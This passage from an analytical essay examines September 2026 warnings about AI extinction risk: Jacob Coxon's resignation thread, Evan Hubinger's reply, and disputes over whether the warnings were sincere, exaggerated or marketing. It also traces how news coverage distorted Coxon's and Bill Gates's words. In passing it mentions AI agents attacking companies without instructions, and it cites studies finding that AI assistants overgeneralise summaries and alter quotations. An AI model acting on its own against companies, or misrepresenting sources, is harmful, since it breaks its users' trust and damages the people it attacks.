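Trump also set up a "super intelligence" task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to do its work. The task force's co-chair, Scott Kupor, argued that fixed rules could soon become outdated and have unintended consequences (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can restrain companies about as well as traditional regulation, because of the consequences under securities law. This could work when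 a company misleads investors about its safety controls. It is less clear how this approach would restrain a company that describes a danger accurately and releases the model anyway.

By October the Commerce Department had used the voluntary reviews for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bessent had helped plan a stronger measure, an independent AI regulator similar to the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers, but in September it was still being drafted. Kupor said the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, though it was too early to know.

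Kupor also said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, because all of them wanted to win. But in May, Bessent and Sacks could both have wanted to win and still disagreed about whether the government should see a company's model before its customers do.

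## "It could kill us all": sincere warning, exaggeration or sales pitch

On the evening of 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Americans had been arguing about the subject for two days when Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Coxon's first post had 169 million views five days after he published it. Some readers thought Coxon was saying what he and his colleagues believed. Others thought the thread was an overstatement, an advertisement or a psychological operation.

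### What Coxon claimed

In the best-known sentence of the thread, Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. His claim is that the developers think extinction is possible, so it would be false if they were pretending, but not if they were sincerely mistaken.

Coxon didn't say how many developers he meant or how likely they thought extinction was. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests that not everyone who builds AI shares the fear. He probably meant many senior people, and more of them at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

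Coxon was blunter when he spoke for himself. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that no other human activity is as dangerous. He also predicted systems that could "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". These phrases look like ordinary hyperbole, since he can hardly think that AI will transform a field in a single night, but he could exaggerate the speed of progress and still mean the danger literally. He gave no probability of his own for extinction, and he was tentative about the remedy, writing that preventing a global race "may require costly actions" such as a temporary ban on improving AI models.

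He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, readers who discount executives' public warnings as exaggerated are making a mistake, because many executives are more afraid than they sound. The public evidence is mixed. According to paddo, Anthropic sent CBS a statement about its strong safeguards after the thread appeared, while members of its staff were posting about extinction. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* quotes Coxon himself objecting to the word "doomer" by telling people to look at what the companies' chief executives say in public. If those statements are already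 so alarming, the chief executives can't be hiding much of their fear.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science. He replied 83 minutes after the thread went up, according to *Follow the Power* by Amuse on X. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

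Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. This is consistent with the first half of his reply, since the risk can be low today and still become serious later. But a reader who sees only the first half may think Hubinger is afraid of current chatbots, and some news reports shortened or reworded what he and Coxon had written.

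His figure also covers a longer period than Coxon's sentence, which is about the years up to 2030 at the latest. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If the risk were 10% over the decade and the same in every year, the risk up to the end of 2030, after 43% of the decade, would be

$$1 - 0.9^{0.43} \approx 4.4\%$$

Hubinger's low estimate for present models suggests that he would put less of the risk in the early years than this calculation does. So he supported Coxon's "could" but did not estimate the chance of extinction by Coxon's deadline.

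Axios explained that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas in ordinary life almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. It said outsiders were hearing a safety alarm instead of a "probabilistic thought experiment". That phrase is misleading, because Hubinger was reporting a belief, not inventing a case to test an idea, and a rough estimate can be meant as literally as an exact one. If he means "somewhere between 2% and 40%", outsiders have understood him well enough.

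Several colleagues also backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Anna Wang, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that nobody had a workable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI (Infobae, 2026, *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como "operación psicológica"*). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after the thread, worded his warning more carefully, writing that he expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people "could" then die.

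### Earlier versions of the warning

People made such claims long before anyone had an AI product to sell. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

In June 2015, six months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman joked to a conference audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In February that year, he had written in earnest on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The greatest threat can still be unlikely to happen, so the joke exaggerated a fear he had already stated soberly. Readers misinterpret it if they quote it as a confession or dismiss it as only a joke.

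In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability or date. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it without exaggerating, because a 1% chance of losing everyone is worse on average than many disasters governments already prepare for.

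In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, say that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. They add that they don't mean this as hyperbole. Their claim is conditional, like Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, but they write "will" where Coxon and Hubinger wrote "could".

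### Exaggeration

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped launch the research group Google Brain, called the warnings of September 2026 "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable. He accepts that AI brings real risks, including in cybersecurity, but thinks talk of extinction distracts from the practical engineering that would reduce them. His case is strongest on testing, because engineers can check whether a safeguard stops today's models from breaking into a computer but can't run that check on a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

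Someone who calls a warning exaggerated may mean that the speaker is overstating what she believes, or that she believes something false. Ng's remark about science fiction is about whether the warnings are true. *Existential Risk?*, a letter in a newsletter, responded similarly to the 2023 statement. Its writer had great respect for scientists who had signed the statement but did not share their fear. In 2026 Ng also questioned motives. He thought the industry had used an earlier wave of PR partly to influence regulation and get publicity, and he described a new "wave of PR" with "probably similar purposes".

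Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, agreed on a television panel that AI companies had been reckless but rejected the conclusion that others drew from the incidents, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026). On this view, Coxon could be sincere but mistaken.

The view of Nvidia's Jensen Huang is less clear. He opposes a broad slowdown and says that safety is "an engineering problem, not a legal one", but someone could take that position and still think Coxon's fears are reasonable. People have also quoted him as calling the thread "outlandish", but paddo looked for the original source and couldn't find one, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he thinks.

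What Coxon and Hubinger said next is the main reason to doubt that they were overstating their beliefs. Like Yudkowsky, Coxon stood by his words under criticism, and Hubinger added a number to them. Coxon's one concession came when Wired asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners on safety and he said "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X. This seems to conflict with his charge that neither company is acting responsibly. He may have meant that Anthropic follows its own rules but that no set of rules makes it responsible to join the race.

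### Marketing and protective regulation

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the best case for the marketing reading. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors who pay that much want to own the most powerful technology in history. A warning that AI might end the species makes it sound that powerful, and Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely deal with your e-mail.

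Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that they can be both alarmist and advertising. He does not accuse Coxon of lying. Both men could be right, because Serazio is arguing about the effect of the words, while Coxon was writing about intentions when he said the fear "is not a marketing stunt".

Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, concluded that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses while the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. Customers also have little reason to like Hubinger's message that Anthropic does not yet know how to control what it expects to build.

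This reply is more convincing about customers than about investors. Investors who hear that a company may build superintelligence can imagine enormous profits if all goes well. If everyone dies, it makes no difference which shares they owned, so the risk of extinction gives them no financial reason to value the company less. They should worry about the regulation that the warning might provoke, but Serazio's argument still holds if they think regulation is unlikely.

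Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks the companies want regulation. He argued that they have no "moats", or lasting advantages over competitors, and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Critics of Amodei's essay likewise thought that he wanted rules to protect established companies. Eisman's reading depends on the companies being weak and afraid of competitors, while Serazio's depends on investors thinking them immensely powerful. Both might be true of a company, but evidence for one reading doesn't necessarily support the other.

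Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving models fits Eisman's theory badly, because it would stop the leading companies first. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would take away the product their investors are hoping for. The rules Amodei requested a few days later, with their thresholds and outside evaluators, would more plausibly protect those companies from competitors. But Coxon didn't write those rules, and Eisman would need to show that Coxon was helping Amodei get them.

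David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, pointed out on the *All-In* podcast that Coxon had produced no document and revealed no hidden incident. Coxon had made a forecast, which the press treated as a disclosure. Sacks also argued that the thread had reached the public through an existing network of activists. Amuse on X traced that network's funding. A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose staff were among the first to share the thread. Tallinn had also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

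Sacks is right that Coxon revealed no new fact about AI systems. Hubinger's reply revealed something about him, since heads of alignment research at companies don't often publish their odds of human extinction. The grants are weaker evidence, because a rich man might fund both an AI company and its critics either to profit from regulation or because he sincerely feared AI and wanted careful people to build it while others kept watch. Amuse on X itself concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

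### A staged resignation

Elon Musk wrote that the resignation looked like a set-up and later called it a psychological operation. Coxon replied with a selfie and said that he was real and so were his beliefs. Musk offered no evidence, according to Infobae, which cites Forbes. Musk owns both X, where the thread spread, and xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

Other people did find signs of planning:

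- The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story about the resignation 18 minutes before the thread appeared.
- Three professional advocates for AI safety shared the thread within 15 minutes.
- Coxon told CNN that he had written it with a friend and asked other people to repost it, so that it would go "a bit viral" (in Infobae's Spanish version of his words).
- In 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation that supports work on long-term risks, according to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026).

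Most of this is how people normally release news. paddo notes that a newspaper with an exclusive agrees not to publish before a set time, and that anyone leaving with a message would arrange this. Coxon also admitted to part of the planning.

A more serious charge is that Coxon was dishonest about how he got attention. When the television presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon replied, "Not at all." Two weeks later the publication Pirate Wires claimed in a post that a public relations firm had been booking his interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) includes a copy of the post. The claim rests on unnamed sources, and Coxon could have hired help after the interview with Baier. If he already had the firm's help when he answered, he misled viewers, which would be a reason to trust him less on other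 matters that only he can vouch for, such as what executives say in private. It would not be evidence about whether Hubinger and Marks meant what they wrote.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thinks that an ideological group organised the publicity, but that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". He says Coxon was already afraid of AI before he joined either company. Goertzel meant this to discredit the story of an innocent programmer who suddenly became frightened. It does weaken that story, but it also makes it much less likely that Coxon invented his fear for the thread. The 2022 scholarship also suggests that he did not invent it.

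Musk was suspicious at first, but on a podcast the following Monday he said that many people from Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their models were very dangerous, and added, "I think we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). He may still have thought that somebody had staged the resignation.

### Testing whether the speakers meant it

As in the earlier calculation about "AI could kill us all", a fact is evidence that a speaker is sincere only if an insincere one would have been less likely to produce it. Private messages are useful because their writers did not expect the public to read them, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years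 later OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that one of the company's goals was to avoid a dictatorship based on advanced AI.

These e-mails match what Altman was saying publicly in 2015, when OpenAI had no products to advertise. But Musk was already known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his support. A person looking for money may agree with a donor's fears in private as readily as in public. The e-mails are also too old and too few to test Coxon's claim that executives in 2026 soften their words for the press.

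What Coxon gave up is a second kind of evidence. He left about two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gains nothing if fear raises the company's valuation. He kept shares in OpenAI, which he also attacked. Accounts of his time at Anthropic range from under two months to four months, so he had less invested there than his "three years" at both companies may suggest. He also gained a good deal, so a clever opportunist could have made the same choice. He told Wired that he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing body, and Gizmodo observed that he would have more options than the week before. Big Technology adds that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast invitations and book deals.

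Hubinger's reply is harder to explain by self-interest. He kept his job and said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important problem, a few weeks before it hoped to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. He turned out to be fairly safe, because Amodei told CNN five days later, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hubinger may have guessed that his chief executive would take it well, but an employee who wanted only to help the sale could have stayed silent.

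The developers are still building AI, but they might do so whether or not they believe it could kill us all. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger but think nobody else will act responsibly, and Marks gave commercial pressure as another reason they keep building. Both explanations are convenient for the company, and an outsider can't tell from them how much an employee would give up if a rival agreed to stop.

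Later events do little to show which reading is right. Anthropic's shares were trading by the end of November, so the warnings did not prevent the sale that Big Technology thought they might harm. The warnings also did not quickly produce the protective rules that Eisman expected, since the accord that the companies signed with Trump in late September was voluntary. In any case, outcomes are weak evidence of intent, because people often fail to get what they want and sometimes benefit from things they did not plan.

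Surveys of researchers avoid some of these problems, because respondents get little publicity for their answers. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked scientists who had published at leading machine learning conferences how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When it asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. A 2023 repeat of the survey, with 2,778 respondents, had the same two medians, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

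Many researchers take the possibility seriously even when they have nothing to sell, which supports the core of what Coxon said. The surveys don't support his deadline, because these questions didn't include one. Respondents could also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. The 5% and 10% figures shouldn't be treated as precise either. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet it received the higher figure. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording or chance. Only about one in six of the researchers invited replied. Both surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

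### How a sincere warning can serve an interest

Interests can affect which sincere people get heard. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think extinction by AI quite likely, and that a company founded on this fear hires 80 of them. The 80 can speak with complete honesty and still give the public the impression that "the people building AI" are terrified, although the other 900 researchers are not. Journalists select in a similar way when they interview the researcher who resigned and not the colleague who thinks everything is fine.

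Interests can also affect what people believe. A researcher who has spent years on a technology, and owns shares in the company developing it, may find it easy to think that it will be the most important invention in history, for good or ill. If he works at a careful company, it is even more comfortable to believe that only such a company can be trusted to build it. He would sincerely believe what he says, so testing his sincerity would not reveal the influence of his interests.

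Those tests can't show that he is right about AI. Big Technology accepts that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear it, but calls their percentages guesswork because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. The size of his audience doesn't show that he is right either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's thread with Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI, which gave nearly the same warning and got 6.1 million views. Timing seems to explain much of the difference in attention, since Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres and read about AI agents attacking real companies. Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades", in which a claim becomes more believable because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones.

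Agreement among insiders is better evidence than popularity, but weaker than it first appears. Hubinger's LinkedIn page lists a fellowship at MIRI, where Yudkowsky had been arguing for years that AI could cause human extinction. Hubinger is therefore unlikely to have taken up the fear to sell Anthropic's products. But he and many who agree with him learned this fear from the same arguments, so if those arguments contain a mistake, they have probably all made it.

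## How news reports changed two warnings in September 2026

Nineteen days after Coxon posted his thread, NBC's *Meet the Press* broadcast an interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also warned about AI. Journalists shortened, paraphrased and translated what both men had said. They often changed only a word or two, but some of these changes turned a possibility into a forecast or attributed one person's opinion to another.

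### What Gates said

Kristen Welker, who presents the programme, asked Gates whether AI was "powerful enough to end all of humanity", according to The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction*. He replied that it was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths". He added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%", but that no weapon had ever been as powerful as "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools".

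RadarOnline's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Cause 'A Billion Deaths'* (2026) includes more of Gates's answer. He wished it were easier to distinguish someone who wants to design a new drug from someone who wants to design a bioterrorism tool. Because the two are so close, he said, "we do need to monitor any sophisticated model".

Gates was describing a possibility, and he did not say when it might happen or how likely it was. He took the words "powerful enough" from Welker's question and applied them to a smaller disaster, since a billion people are about 12% of everyone alive. He was talking about people who use AI as a weapon, whereas Hubinger was worried about a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align.

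The remark about 100% makes sense only as an answer to Welker, and it means that killing everyone would be hard. Without her question, readers could take 100% for a probability, as if Gates were admitting that he couldn't be completely certain. RadarOnline and the New York Post report *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns* (Reyes, 2026) both added "[of humanity]" after the figure, which alters the quotation but makes its meaning clearer.

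### How the wording changed

NBC released excerpts of the interview on Friday 25 September, two days before the broadcast. Scribner (2026) based his Axios story, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, on them. The same day, the X user Chief Nerd posted a clip, and the conservative site RedState (2026) embedded the post in an article. The celebrity news site TMZ also embedded it after the broadcast, in *Bill Gates Says A.I. Could Kill At Least A Billion People* (2026). In India, Hindustan Times covered the interview in *Bill Gates' big AI warning*, and Rai (2026) covered it for Business Standard in *AI could cause a billion deaths, safety concerns 'not a hoax'*.

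| Report or post | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Nerd on X | "Bill Gates predicts that AI could 'drive events that cause a billion deaths'" | A possibility becomes a prediction, and the people misusing AI disappear |
| The Daily Beast, headline | "Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction" | A possibility becomes a prediction |
| Scribner, first sentence | Gates "can see a future where AI wipes out humanity" | A billion deaths become everyone's, and AI seems to act alone |
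| TMZ, headline | "A.I. Could Kill At Least A Billion People" | "A billion" becomes a minimum, and AI seems to act alone |
| Hindustan Times, first sentence | Events which could kill "billions" | One billion becomes several |
| Reyes, second paragraph | Abuse of AI could "lead to humanity's near extinction" | A billion deaths become nearly everyone's |
| Rai, headline | "AI could cause a billion deaths" | The people misusing AI disappear |

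Gates described a possibility, so a century without such a disaster would not count against his statement as it would against a prediction. The phrase "predicts that AI could" mixes prediction with possibility, and readers who remember only "predicts" and the number will remember a forecast. RedState's writer noticed that the clip did not show whether Gates had explained why the deaths might not happen, but included the post anyway.

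"At least a billion" is harder to fault. A crane powerful enough to lift ten tonnes can lift at least ten tonnes, and Gates's remark about 100% suggests that he could imagine more than a billion deaths. But someone who reads that AI could kill "at least a billion" will probably picture a disaster that kills no fewer than a billion people. The New York Post's "near extinction" is also compatible with Gates's answer, but he didn't say it. Scribner's first sentence conflicts with the answer, and he quoted the remark about 100% a few lines below it.

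"AI could kill a billion people" is an ordinary way to talk about misuse, just as people say that cars kill. But by September 2026 readers had spent two months hearing about AI agents that attacked companies without instructions, so many would have assumed that Gates meant AI acting on its own. That mistake makes his policy views hard to follow. He told NBC that an emergency "kill switch" for AI would not be enough. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Powerful Enough To Enable A Billion Deaths'* explained that this was because a kill switch would not deal with people who use AI for cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons. Rai and The Daily Beast both mentioned misuse in their first sentences, so only people who stopped at the headline missed it.

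Some journalists warned readers against the mistake. The Free Press Journal stated that Gates "did not predict that such deaths will happen". The Nigerian site Nairametrics reported Welker's question and explained that Gates had not said AI would necessarily cause extinction. However, it left out the remark about 100%, which is the best evidence that he had not said so.

Israel National News also explained that the billion deaths were not a prediction, but it misquoted him. Its quotation had "definitely" instead of "certainly" and "malicious people" instead of "people with ill intent", though the meaning was still right. Changes like these often appear when someone translates a quotation into another language and back. TMZ quoted him accurately, but under a misleading headline.

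### The question to Trump

On 29 September, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, a reporter at the White House told President Trump that Gates had warned that AI could kill up to a billion people, and Trump replied that Gates wasn't saying that now. "Up to" makes the figure a maximum, and this version again leaves out the people misusing AI. But the broadcaster translated the exchange, so the reporter's English may have been closer to what Gates said.

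Inforos' *Трамп* ("Trump"), a Russian report that cites the news agency TASS, has a longer version of the reply. In it, Trump said he didn't care what Gates had said before, because Gates had said the exact opposite the previous day. TASS noted that Trump did not explain where he had heard Gates speak that day, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Gates Says 'a Billion Deaths.' Trump Retires the Word 'AI.'* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage. On the Sunday, Gates had told NBC the danger was "not a hoax at all". Without a source for the later statement, Trump's answer is poor evidence that Gates had changed his mind.

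Russian headlines then changed Trump's answer. He had talked about what Gates was saying, but the heading of RIA Novosti's *Гейтс больше боится возможной гибели миллиарда человек от ИИ, заявил Трамп* (2026) was about what Gates feared. The heading kept the negation, stating that according to Trump Gates "no longer fears" a billion deaths. The page's title, which browsers and search engines display, omits the word *не* ("not"). *Больше не боится* means "no longer fears", but *больше боится* means "fears more", so anyone who saw only the title would have read that Gates was now more afraid. Inforos wrote in its headline that Gates no longer thought AI "will" cause the deaths, which made it seem that he had withdrawn a forecast he had never made.

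### What happened to Coxon's sentences

A missing "not" also reversed one of Coxon's sentences. According to the long extract from his thread in Hindustan Times, he wrote, "At OpenAI, many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Breitbart, a conservative news site, left out the "not", so OpenAI's staff appeared to understand the danger very well. Coxon's next sentence is that the stakes are "well-understood" at Anthropic. This contrasts with his original sentence but seems to agree with Breitbart's version, so readers had little chance of noticing the error, which was probably accidental. The error also removed an exception Coxon had made to his claim that AI's developers fear extinction.

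Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The Turkish business magazine Ekonomist changed this to "within 10 years", which more than doubles the time. The usual Turkish expression for a decade means "ten years", which may explain the mistake. The magazine did attribute the belief to people who develop AI models, as Coxon had.

Some English-language reports kept the date but attributed the belief to Coxon himself. NDTV's *'Self-regulation Is Not Enough'*, which reprints a news agency's report, describes him as warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as does Hindustan Times' *Why does Bill Gates want AI laws?* This is a reasonable guess about his views, because he had been building AI until that day and wrote in the same thread that no other human activity is as dangerous.

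But Coxon gives no deadline of his own in the thread, and the two versions need different evidence. Other people could check his claim about what developers believe by asking them, but even if every developer sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone by 2030, that would not show that it could.

TMZ reported that Coxon had warned of "a 10% chance" of an apocalypse caused by AI. The figure came from Hubinger, who had written that the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. TMZ changed the speaker, turned a minimum into an exact figure and left out the period. A reader who took the date from NDTV and the number from TMZ would conclude that Coxon had forecast a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, although neither he nor Hubinger had written that.

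### How often exaggeration enters the news

A few reports picked because their wording changed can show how such changes happen, but measuring how often they happen requires a sample chosen for some other reason. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, claims that one thing causes another when the paper showed only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals.

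| Exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release had it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases. When a release was accurate, journalists added exaggeration in only 10% to 18% of stories. Sumner and colleagues' study was observational, so something else could explain part of the link. For example, press officers and journalists might independently overstate a very exciting finding.

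NBC's excerpts served much the same purpose as a press release, and they quoted Gates accurately. The exaggerations came later, from reporters, headline writers and people on X. The British figures suggest that exaggerations less often start after the press release, though a university's paper on diet is very different from a billionaire's warning about mass death.

### What a headline does to readers who continue

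Accurate text does not always undo a misleading headline. In *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people identical articles under different headlines. A factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the past decade, and its headline emphasised either the small rise or the long decline. An opinion article contrasted the views of an expert who thought genetically modified food was safe and a layperson who thought it was dangerous. Its misleading headline reflected the layperson's view.

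Misleading headlines on the factual articles made people remember the contents less well, but they still drew sensible conclusions. On the opinion articles, the headline affected their conclusions too. People who read in the headline that modified food might be dangerous expected it to cause more public health problems than other readers did, although everyone had read the same expert's views. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline steers readers towards one interpretation, which they then struggle to correct.

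Gates's interview resembles the opinion articles more than the factual ones, because readers could not look up the right answer. Someone who starts Rai's article with "AI could cause a billion deaths" in mind may therefore keep thinking of AI acting alone, even after reading about "people with malicious intent" in the first paragraph. This is a plausible extension of the experiment's results, but the experiment did not test it. It used only a few articles, on subjects less frightening than AI.

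Many people never read the first paragraph. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that people had shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them. Some of them may have read the article elsewhere, but the result suggests that headlines often spread without the corrections below them. The same thing happened with the Air Force drone story, when a tweet included the word "simulation" only in an attached screenshot.

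### Summaries written by language models

Language models can make similar changes when they summarise. For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original, for example by turning "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Even when asked for accuracy, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by humans.

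Changing "helped" to "helps" is similar to changing "could" to "predicts", because both remove a limit that the original author put on a claim. But the researchers studied science, not interviews, and developers have since replaced the models they tested.

In *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (BBC, 2025), BBC journalists gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to the BBC's website and asked them 100 questions about the news. The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

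Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Broadcasters have some interest in finding fault with assistants that compete for their audience. Neither study measured how often human reporters make the same mistakes, so the studies don't show that TMZ would have informed a reader better than an assistant.

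Software can also help find changed wording, depending on what it checks. The Stochastic Parrot used two language models to compare 27 reports about Gates and concluded that all of them had kept the figure of a billion. The only edit it listed in his sentence was that some outlets had cut or replaced "you know". But most of the important changes to Gates's warning were in headlines and paraphrases, where nobody claimed to be quoting him.
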